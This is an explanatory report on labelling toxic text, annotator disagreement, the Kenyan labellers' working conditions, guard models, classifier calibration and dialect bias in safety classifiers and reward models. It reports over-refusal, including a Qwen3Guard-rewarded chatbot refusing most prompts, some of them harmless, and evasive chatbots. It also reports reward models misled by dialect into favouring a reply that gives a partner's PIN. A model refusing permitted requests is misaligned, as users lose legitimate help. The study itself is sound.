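Separate estimates for different annotators show who objects to a post. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built a classifier with one output for every annotator and most of the network shared across the outputs. They tested it on seven tasks, including detecting hate speech in 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled by 18 annotators. It predicted the majority label as well as or better than a classifier trained only on majority labels. The spread of its outputs also better indicated which posts people would disagree about, so a moderation service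 could send those posts to a person.

Giving a model one output per annotator becomes impractical with thousands of crowdworkers, so newer methods group annotators. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) models the annotator's demographic group together with the group that the comment targets. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to give the same labels, whatever their background, and reports better results than majority vote or one model per annotator. Grouping by labels seems safer where people of the same gender or ethnicity disagree as much as they did in Ali and colleagues' study.

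These methods mostly aim at better classifiers. Ali and colleagues also tested what different ways of combining ratings do to a chatbot. They trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings with DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' replies for toxicity:

| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
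| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each reply | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The last method did badly at least partly because raters differed on about 85% of replies, which left little to train on. Averaging did better than using one rater, even though both give the same amount of data, one label per reply. The average contains information from everyone who rated the reply, including how strongly they felt. Five-point ratings also worked better than yes-or-no ratings, reducing toxicity by 0.242 compared with 0.198. The prompts all concerned gender, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of abuse.

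Keeping the disagreement in the labels only postpones a decision, because the chatbot has to give one reply and training requires a single reward. Suvarna and colleagues would use the targeted group's judgment as the standard, which would make the comment about the boyfriend toxic. OpenAI's auditors treated disagreement as a reason to clarify the instructions. Clearer instructions help with questions a rule can settle, such as whether a quoted slur counts, but they help less when people understand the rule and still disagree about whether a joke is demeaning.

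### OpenAI's labellers in Kenya

The studies above mostly used volunteers or crowdworkers for short tasks, but commercial labellers can read abusive text all day for months. The best-documented case comes from a TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), which drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four workers who asked to remain anonymous.

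In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000, with Sama, a San Francisco company that employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages of text. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled them, split into teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector that checked ChatGPT's output, and confirmed that the work also helped it remove toxic text from training data.

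The workers and Sama gave different accounts of the conditions:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour after tax | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

A worker who labelled 250 passages in a shift would have about two minutes for each, and some passages were longer than 1,000 words. Most workers were junior labellers on a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, which Sama said also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

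All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. Four accounts are too few to establish how common such harm was among the three dozen workers, but the documents support much of what the four said about pay. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling. It said it had understood that workers could have individual counselling and decline any task without penalty.

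The work also raised questions that labelling guidelines leave open. One labeller asked OpenAI how to classify a story in which a rape victim later appears to consent, and the documents contain no answer.

The contracts ended early because of a different project. In February 2022 Sama began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and delivered 1,400 of them. A billing document listed some as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began, and that it then cancelled all its work for the company. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication and said it had not opened them. Four workers said their managers attributed the cancellation to bad publicity from a TIME article that month about Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

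Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months earlier than planned. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects without the bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled managers saying they no longer wanted to expose staff to such content. The workers replied that the job was how they provided for their families.

### Organisations and lawsuits since

Workers in Kenya have since organised, forming the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. *Data Workers Organizing* (Mathenge) traces the union to the problems of data workers at Sama in Nairobi. A separate group, the Data Labelers Association, represents people who produce training data for AI. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the association wants better pay, benefits and mental health services, and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey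 Asia, used to annotate pornography for an AI data company and then worked a second job secretly writing the messages of supposed sex chatbots. Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Both jobs show that the AI industry's demand for distressing work in Kenya went beyond the OpenAI contract, though neither involved labelling chatbot replies as toxic.

Recent legal action is mostly about other kinds of work, such as deciding whether posts, images and videos should stay on social media. Social media moderators also see disturbing material, and some have worked for the same outsourcing companies as chatbot labellers, but their claims aren't direct evidence about chatbot labelling. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports on a suit against Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings. The dispute over the mental health of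 Meta's moderators in Nairobi was still going on in November 2026, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026).

In September 2026 the French union CGT and two Kenyan organisations served formal notice on Teleperformance, a French company that runs call centres and digital services. They accuse its Kenyan subsidiary of failing to respect employees' fundamental rights, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports. This complaint is also about outsourced work in general.

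### Replacing human labels with AI labels

If a language model can apply a written policy, developers may not need people to read so much abuse. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tested this at Anthropic. They replaced the human comparisons for harmlessness with comparisons by a language model, which followed a list of about ten written principles. The method has four steps:

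1. A chatbot trained only to be helpful answers prompts that red-teamers wrote to provoke harmful replies.
2. The chatbot criticises each reply under one of the principles and rewrites it, usually several times. The researchers train a model to imitate the final versions.
3. The new model writes two replies to each harmful prompt, and a language model chooses the better one under one of the principles.
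4. The researchers combine these choices with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a reward model on the mixture and use it for reinforcement learning.

One of the model's instructions was to remove anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", so the method targets harm broadly. Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than chatbots of similar helpfulness trained on human harmlessness comparisons. However, they were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. This favoured the new method, because the older chatbots had learned to be evasive from earlier crowdworkers who rewarded evasive replies.

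The researchers also wanted to make the training goals easier to inspect. Ten principles are short enough for anyone to read, unlike tens of thousands of human comparisons, which nobody can read and summarise. A developer who changes a principle can have a model redo all the comparisons without hiring anyone. Using a model also means that fewer people have to read descriptions of torture for a living.

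Critics of the approach worry about whose judgment the labels represent. Ali and colleagues object that fixing the principles in advance bypasses human disagreement and may impose a narrow set of values. The Constitutional AI researchers admitted that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and warned that automation can obscure how decisions are made.

AI labels also contain errors. *Rating the Raters* (2026), one of several recent studies of these errors, tested whether language models apply the same standard to hateful comments about different groups. In 82 of 126 combinations of model and targeted group, the model's threshold for calling a comment hateful shifted by a statistically significant amount. If one such model labels a whole dataset, its bias affects every label, and there are no other raters to offset it.

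Models also disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared AI labels on BeaverTails, a dataset that covers harms beyond toxicity, and found that any two models disagreed on 10% to 20% of samples. Earlier studies found more disagreement between people. But lower disagreement doesn't mean AI labels are more accurate, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

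Developers therefore still need some human labels, if only to check the AI ones. This is clearest when they want to know how people react. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) examines when language models can estimate a group's views better than human raters. In one test, people and models estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. The researchers can score those estimates only because members of each group have already rated the comments. Constitutional AI also relied on people to write the principles and red-teaming prompts, compare replies for helpfulness and judge the finished chatbot.

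Reducing human labelling might not satisfy the workers. The Data Labelers Association is asking for better conditions, and Sama's staff lost income when their project ended. The Cairo Review's *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) argues that multinational companies should protect data workers and answer for their wellbeing. A developer could do that and still use AI labels for most of the text. People would label the cases on which models disagree, along with a random sample of the rest to check for mistakes that all the models share.

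## Training a safety classifier and checking it for bias

Once people have labelled enough text, a developer can train a classifier to predict the labels. The developer usually starts from a pretrained language model, which has learned from other text that "you disgust me" and "you make me sick" mean much the same. The classifier therefore has a good chance of recognising the second phrase even if only the first was in the labelled examples.

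### From a language model to probabilities

Markov and colleagues built OpenAI's moderation model from a small GPT model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next token, with eight small networks. Each network gives the probability that a text belongs to one category. Five cover the main categories in OpenAI's policy, and the other three cover the most severe kinds of sexual content, hate and violence. The researchers found that separate networks caused less interference between categories than a single network with eight outputs.

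Training compares each probability with the label and adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For one category, with label y (1 if the text is toxic, 0 if not) and predicted probability p, it is

L = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)].

With several categories, the training program adds up their losses. A toxic text has a loss of 0.11 if the model gives it a 0.9 probability of being toxic, 0.69 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The formula also works with soft labels. If 40% of raters called a comment toxic, the loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 0.4.

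Toxic text is rare, which makes training harder. If 0.5% of the examples are toxic, a model that gives every text a 0.005 probability of being toxic has an average loss of only 0.03, but it can't tell toxic texts from safe ones. Developers therefore collect extra toxic examples or give each one more weight in the loss. The mixture they choose affects how strict the classifier becomes. When the developers of Qwen3Guard raised the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from 1:1 to 2:1, the model began to rate some borderline texts as safe that it had rated as unsafe, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

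Changing the mix of toxic and safe texts in the training data also distorts the classifier's probabilities. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of toxic and safe texts gives a reply a 94% probability of being toxic, which is odds of about 16 to 1. If 0.5% of replies in real traffic are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 199 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 16 to 199, or a probability of about 7%. This correction assumes that the toxic texts in training resemble those in real traffic, and that the safe texts do too, which is rarely quite true.

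OpenAI tried to compensate for differences between public text and its own traffic by adding a loss term that penalised the model for representing the two differently. With only public labels, this raised the score for detecting hate on company traffic from 0.42 to 0.49. Once labelled texts from the service were available, it lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.82.

The team also used its classifiers to find wrong labels. It split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the half it was not trained on. When a model's prediction differed from a label, the team flagged the text. People checked a sample of the flagged texts, and if more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, the team had all the flagged texts labelled again.

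### Held-out tests and calibration

A classifier can memorise its training examples, so developers test it on labelled texts kept out of training. Recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic. Many papers combine them into one number, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), often multiplied by 100.

A classifier's test score measures its agreement with a particular labelling policy. Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's model with Perspective API on a scale where 1 is perfect. On comments that Jigsaw had labelled for toxicity, OpenAI's model scored 0.93 and Perspective 0.98. On public texts labelled for hate under OpenAI's policy, OpenAI's model scored 0.80 and Perspective 0.69. A developer choosing between them would learn more by testing both on a few hundred texts labelled under their own policy.

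F1 depends only on which texts the classifier flags. A developer who uses the probabilities themselves, for example as a reward, also needs them to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the replies given a probability of 0.7 should be toxic. To measure this, researchers group texts by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with the share that people labelled toxic. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size.

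Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, measured calibration on chatbot responses that people had labelled for harm, broadly defined. Jev, a commercial classifier that returns only a probability, had a calibration error of 0.014. Two open guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, had higher errors of 0.049 and 0.056. Despite this low average error, Jev rated 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe with at least 93% confidence. It never confidently flagged a harmless response.

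### Fixed categories and written policies

The OpenAI model has its eight categories built in. To add a ninth, such as mockery of someone's accent, a developer has to get people to label examples and then retrain the model. In return, the model is small and fast, and it gives a separate probability for each category.

Guard models write their classifications as text. Qwen3Guard receives a description of the task, a list of harm categories with definitions, the conversation, and a required answer format. It writes a label and a category. A developer who wants a numerical score can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible labels. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a single model that detects harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. Detecting refusals helps developers notice over-refusal during training.

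A guard model whose prompt includes a list of categories may keep applying the list it was trained on even after a developer changes the wording. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists Qwen3Guard and WildGuard as not accepting custom categories. gpt-oss-safeguard and Nvidia's Nemotron Guard do accept them.

OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard for developers who want to supply the whole policy. The model reads the policy together with the text each time it classifies something (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). It reasons step by step before it gives a label, and developers can read the reasoning and choose how much the model reasons (OpenAI, *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*). A developer could edit a paragraph of the policy to have quoted slurs judged by stance instead of wording.

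| | OpenAI moderation model (2022) | WildGuard (2024) | Qwen3Guard (2025) | gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Small; exact size not given | 7 billion | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 20 or 120 billion |
| Result | Eight probabilities | Harmful prompt, harmful response, refusal | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category; also refusal | Label with reasoning |
| How to change the policy | Label new examples and retrain | Retrain | Retrain, or reinterpret the middle label | Edit the written policy |

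All four cover harm in the wide sense.

Flexible safety models can be less accurate than trained classifiers, and they need more computation. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, against 43.2% for GPT-5, but that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks. In some recent launches, OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computation for this kind of safety reasoning. Reinforcement learning may need scores for hundreds of thousands of replies, so a developer might use a reasoning model to label a training set and then train a small classifier on the labels. The quality of those labels would depend on how well the policy is written, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025)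 gives advice on wording and length.

Newer guards, such as GLiGuard and HaloGuard 1.0, are mostly designed to be cheaper or more precise. Because a commercial classifier can change whenever its owner updates it, Lee and colleagues scored 4,324 texts again with a newer version of Jev, at a cost of 14 cents. The two versions gave the same verdict on more than 98% of texts in every dataset, and the newer one confidently missed 29 harmful responses, compared with 30 for the older one.

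### Qwen3Guard's middle label

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "Controversial", for text that some policies allow and others forbid. People had given few examples this label, so the developers used models to find more. They split the training data in half and trained a strict model and a lenient one on each half by varying the mixture of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and the developers labelled text "Controversial" where the two models disagreed.

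A developer can then treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The better choice depends on the policy behind the test, as the F1 scores of the 8-billion-parameter model on prompts show:

| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis (wider harm) | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation set (wider harm) | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat (mainly toxicity) | 68.9 | 82.8 |
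| RTP-LX in English (toxicity) | 92.1 | 74.8 |

Strict mode does better on one of the two toxicity tests and loose mode on the other, so even a developer who cares only about toxic language can't pick a mode without looking at examples. Choosing the wrong mode can matter more outside English. Across 30 less common languages in RTP-LX, the average score was 83.9 in strict mode and 43.9 in loose mode.

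The middle label also makes Qwen3Guard's headline results look better than they are. The reported average of 90.0 on seven English prompt tests uses the better mode for each test. With one mode for all seven, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older guard model. On chatbot responses, which matter more for a reward, Qwen3Guard leads in either mode, averaging 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, compared with 79.9 for the best competitor, WildGuard.

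### One million replies

A developer who wants to block toxic replies has to choose a threshold. Suppose a chatbot writes one million replies and 0.5% of them are toxic. At the chosen threshold, the classifier catches 90% of the toxic replies and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 19,900 | 24,400 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 975,100 | 975,600 |
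| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18% of the flagged replies are toxic. The classifier rarely flags a harmless reply, but harmless replies outnumber toxic ones by 199 to 1. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag at most 0.45% of harmless replies.

The same classifier would have a precision of 98% and an F1 score of 0.94 on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, compared with an F1 score of 0.31 on the million replies. Benchmarks often contain a far higher proportion of toxic text than real traffic does, so a high F1 score on a benchmark is a poor guide to how many flags will be correct in use.

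A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more toxic replies. Some systems avoid a single cut-off by sending uncertain cases to a stronger model. Lee and colleagues accepted Jev's classification of a response as safe or harmful when its confidence was at least 93%, and sent the other 19% of responses to the stronger model. At that setting, Jev classified 11.2% of the harmful responses as safe with enough confidence to skip the second check. Raising the requirement to 99% cut this to 1.9% but sent 63% of all responses to the stronger model.

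They chose 93% because it was the lowest setting at which Jev's confident verdicts were right at least 95% of the time on 100 labelled examples. For the newer version of Jev, the same rule would have given 86% because of one or two examples, but they kept 93%. A developer who sets a threshold from so few examples should expect it to shift by chance.

### Why a good blocking threshold can make a bad reward

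A children's homework service might accept the threshold in the example above. The classifier would block nine in ten toxic replies, but it would also replace one in 50 harmless replies with a second attempt or an apology. The errors would annoy some users but would not change the chatbot.

If the developer uses the same flags as a reward, with 0 for a flagged reply and 1 for any other, the wrong flags also affect what the chatbot learns. Wrong flags are rarely spread evenly. If many of the 19,900 wrong flags fall on replies that mention gay people, training makes the chatbot less likely to mention them.

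The yes-or-no reward also discards information. With a threshold of 0.5, a sneer that scores 0.45 gets the same reward as a friendly answer, so training does nothing to remove it. An insult that scores 0.55 gets the same reward as a death threat that scores 0.99, so the chatbot gets no extra reward for moving from threats to insults. Using 1 minus the probability as the reward keeps these differences. Lee and colleagues trained chatbots with both kinds of reward from Jev. Harmful replies that Jev confidently passed became less common in all 11 runs that used the probability, and more common in both runs that used the yes-or-no version.

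False alarms also matter more as training succeeds. Early in training, prompts written to provoke the chatbot might produce toxic replies 30% of the time. With the error rates above, 5% of flags would be wrong. Once only 0.5% of replies are toxic, 82% of flags would be wrong, so most penalties would be for harmless replies. A developer might therefore want a lower false-alarm rate when using the classifier as a reward than when using it as a filter, or a better classifier for the later stages.

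### Identity words

A classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity because the names of some groups often appear next to abuse. An early version of OpenAI's model rated "black women." as hateful with high confidence, and later versions sometimes did the same with "all immigrants." Of the 21 training examples that contained "all immigrants," 17 were hateful. One of the four safe examples warned that threatening to kill all immigrants leads to jail.

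Markov and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by deleting tokens from each flagged text while its score stayed above 0.8. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, which suggests that the model usually relied on the right words. The rest exposed mistakes. Some fragments were so long that the model had probably memorised the text, and a slur with spaces between its letters had shrunk to "e s". Human testers also found that the model gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets.

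Another check is to change only the group named in a sentence and compare the classifier's scores. "My neighbour is Muslim and likes gardening" should score about the same as "My neighbour is Christian and likes gardening". This finds bias related to identity words but can miss bias related to dialect, where the text doesn't name the group.

### African American English

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examines African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans use. Perspective, a toxicity classifier, scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%, although speakers of the dialect understand the first sentence as harmless.

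The researchers analysed two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled, one with about 25,000 tweets and the other with about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, trained a classifier on each collection, and counted how often it wrongly flagged tweets that the crowdworkers had not labelled offensive or abusive:

| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
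|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier correctly labelled 94.3% of tweets in African American English and 87.5% of tweets in white-aligned English, so its accuracy did not reveal that it treated African American English worse. To detect this bias, developers have to compare how often the classifier wrongly flags tweets in each dialect.

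The true gap may be larger, because the researchers treated the crowdworkers' labels as correct. If crowdworkers had wrongly labelled a harmless tweet as offensive, a classifier that did the same was counted as right. The method for estimating dialect also makes mistakes, and it relies on individual words. To check the result without estimating dialect, the researchers ran the first classifier on tweets by people who had reported their race. It labelled tweets by Black users as offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by white users. This comparison assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

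In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial bias in all of them. The problem therefore doesn't come from one badly labelled dataset.

### How the bias reaches the chatbot

Suppose a user asks what Eid is. A biased classifier assigns a 30% probability of being toxic to a friendly answer that mentions Muslims, and 3% to a vague answer about "a festival". If the reward is one minus that probability, the answers receive 0.70 and 0.97, so training favours the vague answer, although neither is toxic.

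Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, looked for this kind of damage in GPT-2. They used four methods to reduce toxicity, none of which was reinforcement learning. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments. Two steered its word choice as it wrote, one with a classifier and the other with a second language model. The fourth had GPT-2 write ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier rated least toxic. All four relied on labels from Civil Comments.

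The researchers then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. PPLM, the method that steers with a classifier, raised perplexity on harmless tweets by a factor of 2.1 for those in white-aligned English and 4.3 for those that mentioned minority groups. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. This ratio reached almost 400 at the strongest setting shown for GeDi, the other steering method, which has an adjustable strength. That extreme setting had badly damaged the model, but the gap widened with strength for every method.

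Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 tweets with GPT-2's own. They judged the continuations from all four methods less toxic, but these strayed from the topic more when the tweet was in African American English. One tweet described confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, and a detoxified model continued it with "in heaven and he was like". Some of the damage probably arose because the training text came from news comments and the test text from Twitter. Welbl and colleagues found a similar loss of coverage for minority groups in the same year. Both studies tested small base models, so they show how labels can cause this damage but don't measure how much of it occurs in a current chatbot.

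*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) later tested 17 reward models, which developers use to train chatbots, on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. The replies differed in helpfulness, safety and other qualities, so the test covers much more than toxicity. The researchers used grammar and spelling rules to turn the prompts and replies into African American English, then checked whether each model still scored the better reply higher.

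The accuracy of all 17 reward models fell on the translated text, by four percentage points on average and by seven in the worst cases. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred a reply that gave a PIN. Dialect bias can therefore lead a reward model to favour unsafe replies as well as penalise harmless ones.

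The reward models also scored translated replies lower than the originals. Odd phrasing may explain part of this gap, because people who speak the dialect rated the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of real texts in the two dialects, six models scored white mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no clear difference. These texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models don't normally score, so neither test settles how large the bias is.

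When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 models gave higher scores to replies in white mainstream English. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer in the mainstream dialect whatever dialect the user writes in. That may not be a fault, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. However, the user's grammar should not cause a model to misjudge which reply is safe.

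### Remedies and how well they work

Developers can add counterexamples to stop a classifier from associating a group with toxicity. OpenAI filled sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either an identity, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it harmless. The classifier could no longer label these sentences correctly based on the word "black" or an insulting adjective alone. The synthetic examples improved hate detection overall, but Markov and colleagues said that they could not fully remove the bias. The word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score, and "her" could raise its score for sexual content.

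Qwen3Guard's developers applied the same idea to a wider range of harms by pairing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. They did not report how much the pairs helped. A related remedy is to balance the data, for example by adding enough harmless sentences about immigrants that mentioning them no longer predicts hate. OpenAI adjusted its mixture of sources in this way to address the "#" problem.

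Neither remedy helps if the labels are wrong, so Sap and colleagues changed the labelling task. They told some crowdworkers which dialect a tweet was probably in, or asked them to consider the author's likely race. Among tweets in African American English, the share that workers said could offend someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1% when they were told the dialect and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider race. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The method takes little extra work, but it requires a guess about each author, and a chatbot's replies have no human author whose background could excuse the wording.

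*Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (Faal and Schmitt, 2022) presents Reinforce-Detoxify, a method that uses multitask training to teach one classifier six tasks: detecting toxicity, identifying its type, and recognising mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation. The tasks share most of the network. Learning to represent "this comment mentions Muslims" separately from "this comment is toxic" is meant to help the classifier confuse the two less often.

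The extra tasks raised the F1 score for toxicity from 0.77 to 0.89. Recall improved from 71% to 90% and precision from 83% to 89%. The researchers had left out comments that some but fewer than half of the raters called toxic. These made up 22% of the data and probably included the hardest cases. The researchers also reported no error rates for separate groups, so the classifier improved on these measures but did not necessarily become less biased.

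They then used the classifier as a reward to train GPT-2 with PPO, and tested the result on sentence openings from Wikipedia about different groups. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 20 continuations was toxic, and the perplexity of the continuations:

| Subject of the prompt | Toxic, before | Toxic, after | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
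| African Americans | 45% | 1.8% | 83 | 78 |
| European Americans | 37% | 1.8% | 84 | 83 |
| Asian Americans | 37% | 3.4% | 81 | 79 |
| Religious beliefs | 45% | 2.0% | 71 | 95 |

Toxicity fell sharply for every group, and the gap between prompts about Black and white Americans disappeared. Text quality stayed about the same except on prompts about religion, where higher perplexity suggests that training made the writing less natural. Faal and Schmitt didn't train a second GPT-2 with the single-task classifier, so it is unclear whether the extra tasks caused the improvements. The prompts were in standard English, so the experiment couldn't detect problems with dialect.

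Language models now supply many of the labels for guard models, but these labels can be biased too. *Rating the Raters* found that the models' standards can vary with the targeted group. Developers who replace crowdworkers with a language model still have to compare false alarms and missed abuse across groups, and repeat the comparison on the chatbot after training.

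## Turning human judgments into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each reply. A developer can compute it from a safety classifier's probability or take it from a reward model trained on comparisons between replies. This choice can affect which habits the chatbot learns.

### The classifier's probability as a reward

If p(x, y) is the classifier's probability that reply y to prompt x is toxic, the reward used in the earlier examples is

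r(x, y) = 1 − p(x, y).

If the classifier is well calibrated, a score of 0.98 means a 2% chance of toxicity whatever the prompt, so the scores can show that every reply to a prompt is acceptable, or that none is. The method is also cheap. Lee and colleagues used a classifier for harm in the broad sense and paid about $2 in classifier fees for each training run. Their chatbots became less helpful, but adding a separate helpfulness score mostly fixed this.

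The classifier doesn't measure whether a reply is useful, so this reward can lead to over-refusal. In reply to the question about the wine stain, "I can't help with that" might score 0.99, just above real advice at 0.98, and the same refusal would score well on every prompt.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes training a four-billion-parameter chatbot with a reward of 1 if Qwen3Guard rated both its reply and any reasoning before it as safe, and 0 otherwise. When the chatbot answered without reasoning first, the share of its replies that another Qwen model judged safe, again in the wide sense, rose from 47.5% to 99.7%. Its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Many of those refusals were probably right, because the test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones. But if the refusal rate covers the whole set, the chatbot must have refused more than 130 of the harmless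 prompts.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of predicting the next token. Its training data consists of pairs of replies in which a person, or a language model in Constitutional AI, has marked the preferred reply, with no target numbers.

To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each reply a positive strength s and assumes that people choose reply A over reply B with probability

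P(A over B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

A reply with three times the strength of its rival wins three times in four. A reward model's score r can be negative, so the strength is set to e^r, which is always positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

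Training should make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. The probability of many independent choices is a product, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A minus sign then makes it a loss to be reduced. For a pair in which someone preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

This is the same cross-entropy that trains a classifier, applied to the question of which reply the person chose.

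Suppose a reward model scores one reply 1.2 and another −0.3. The gap of 1.5 means the model predicts that people will prefer the first reply with probability 0.82. If the labeller chose the first reply, the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If the labeller chose the second, the loss is −log 0.18, or 1.70. The update then raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the other's. The gradient on each score has a magnitude of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. That is 0.18 when the labeller chose the first reply and 0.82 when they chose the second, so one wrong label can undo the effect of several correct ones.

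### What the scores leave out

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both doesn't change the loss, so the scores, like the comparisons they are learned from, can't show whether a reply is acceptable.

The gap between two replies' scores also measures how consistently people prefer one reply, which differs from how much better it is. If 82% of people choose the first reply, the gap should be about 1.5. If nearly everyone finds one polite reply slightly warmer than another, the gap should be large. The gap between a harmless reply and an insult may be small if some people take the insult as a joke, even if it badly hurts the others.

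Bai and colleagues checked whether the difference between their reward models' scores for two replies predicted how often people preferred the higher-scoring one. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident. They used the score itself as the reward, as earlier work had done, but saw no good reason for this. They thought penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve the chatbot's worst replies.

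One remedy is to record how strongly people prefer the better reply. *Llama 2* (2023), which describes a family of chatbots from Meta, adds a margin m to the loss:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m).

The margin is larger when the annotator called the preferred reply "significantly better". With a margin of 1, the example pair has a loss of 0.47 instead of 0.20, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Meta found that the margin made its helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference. Close pairs remained hard to rank. Meta's safety model gave the annotator's choice the higher score in 94% of pairs marked "significantly better" and in 55% of those with a negligible difference.

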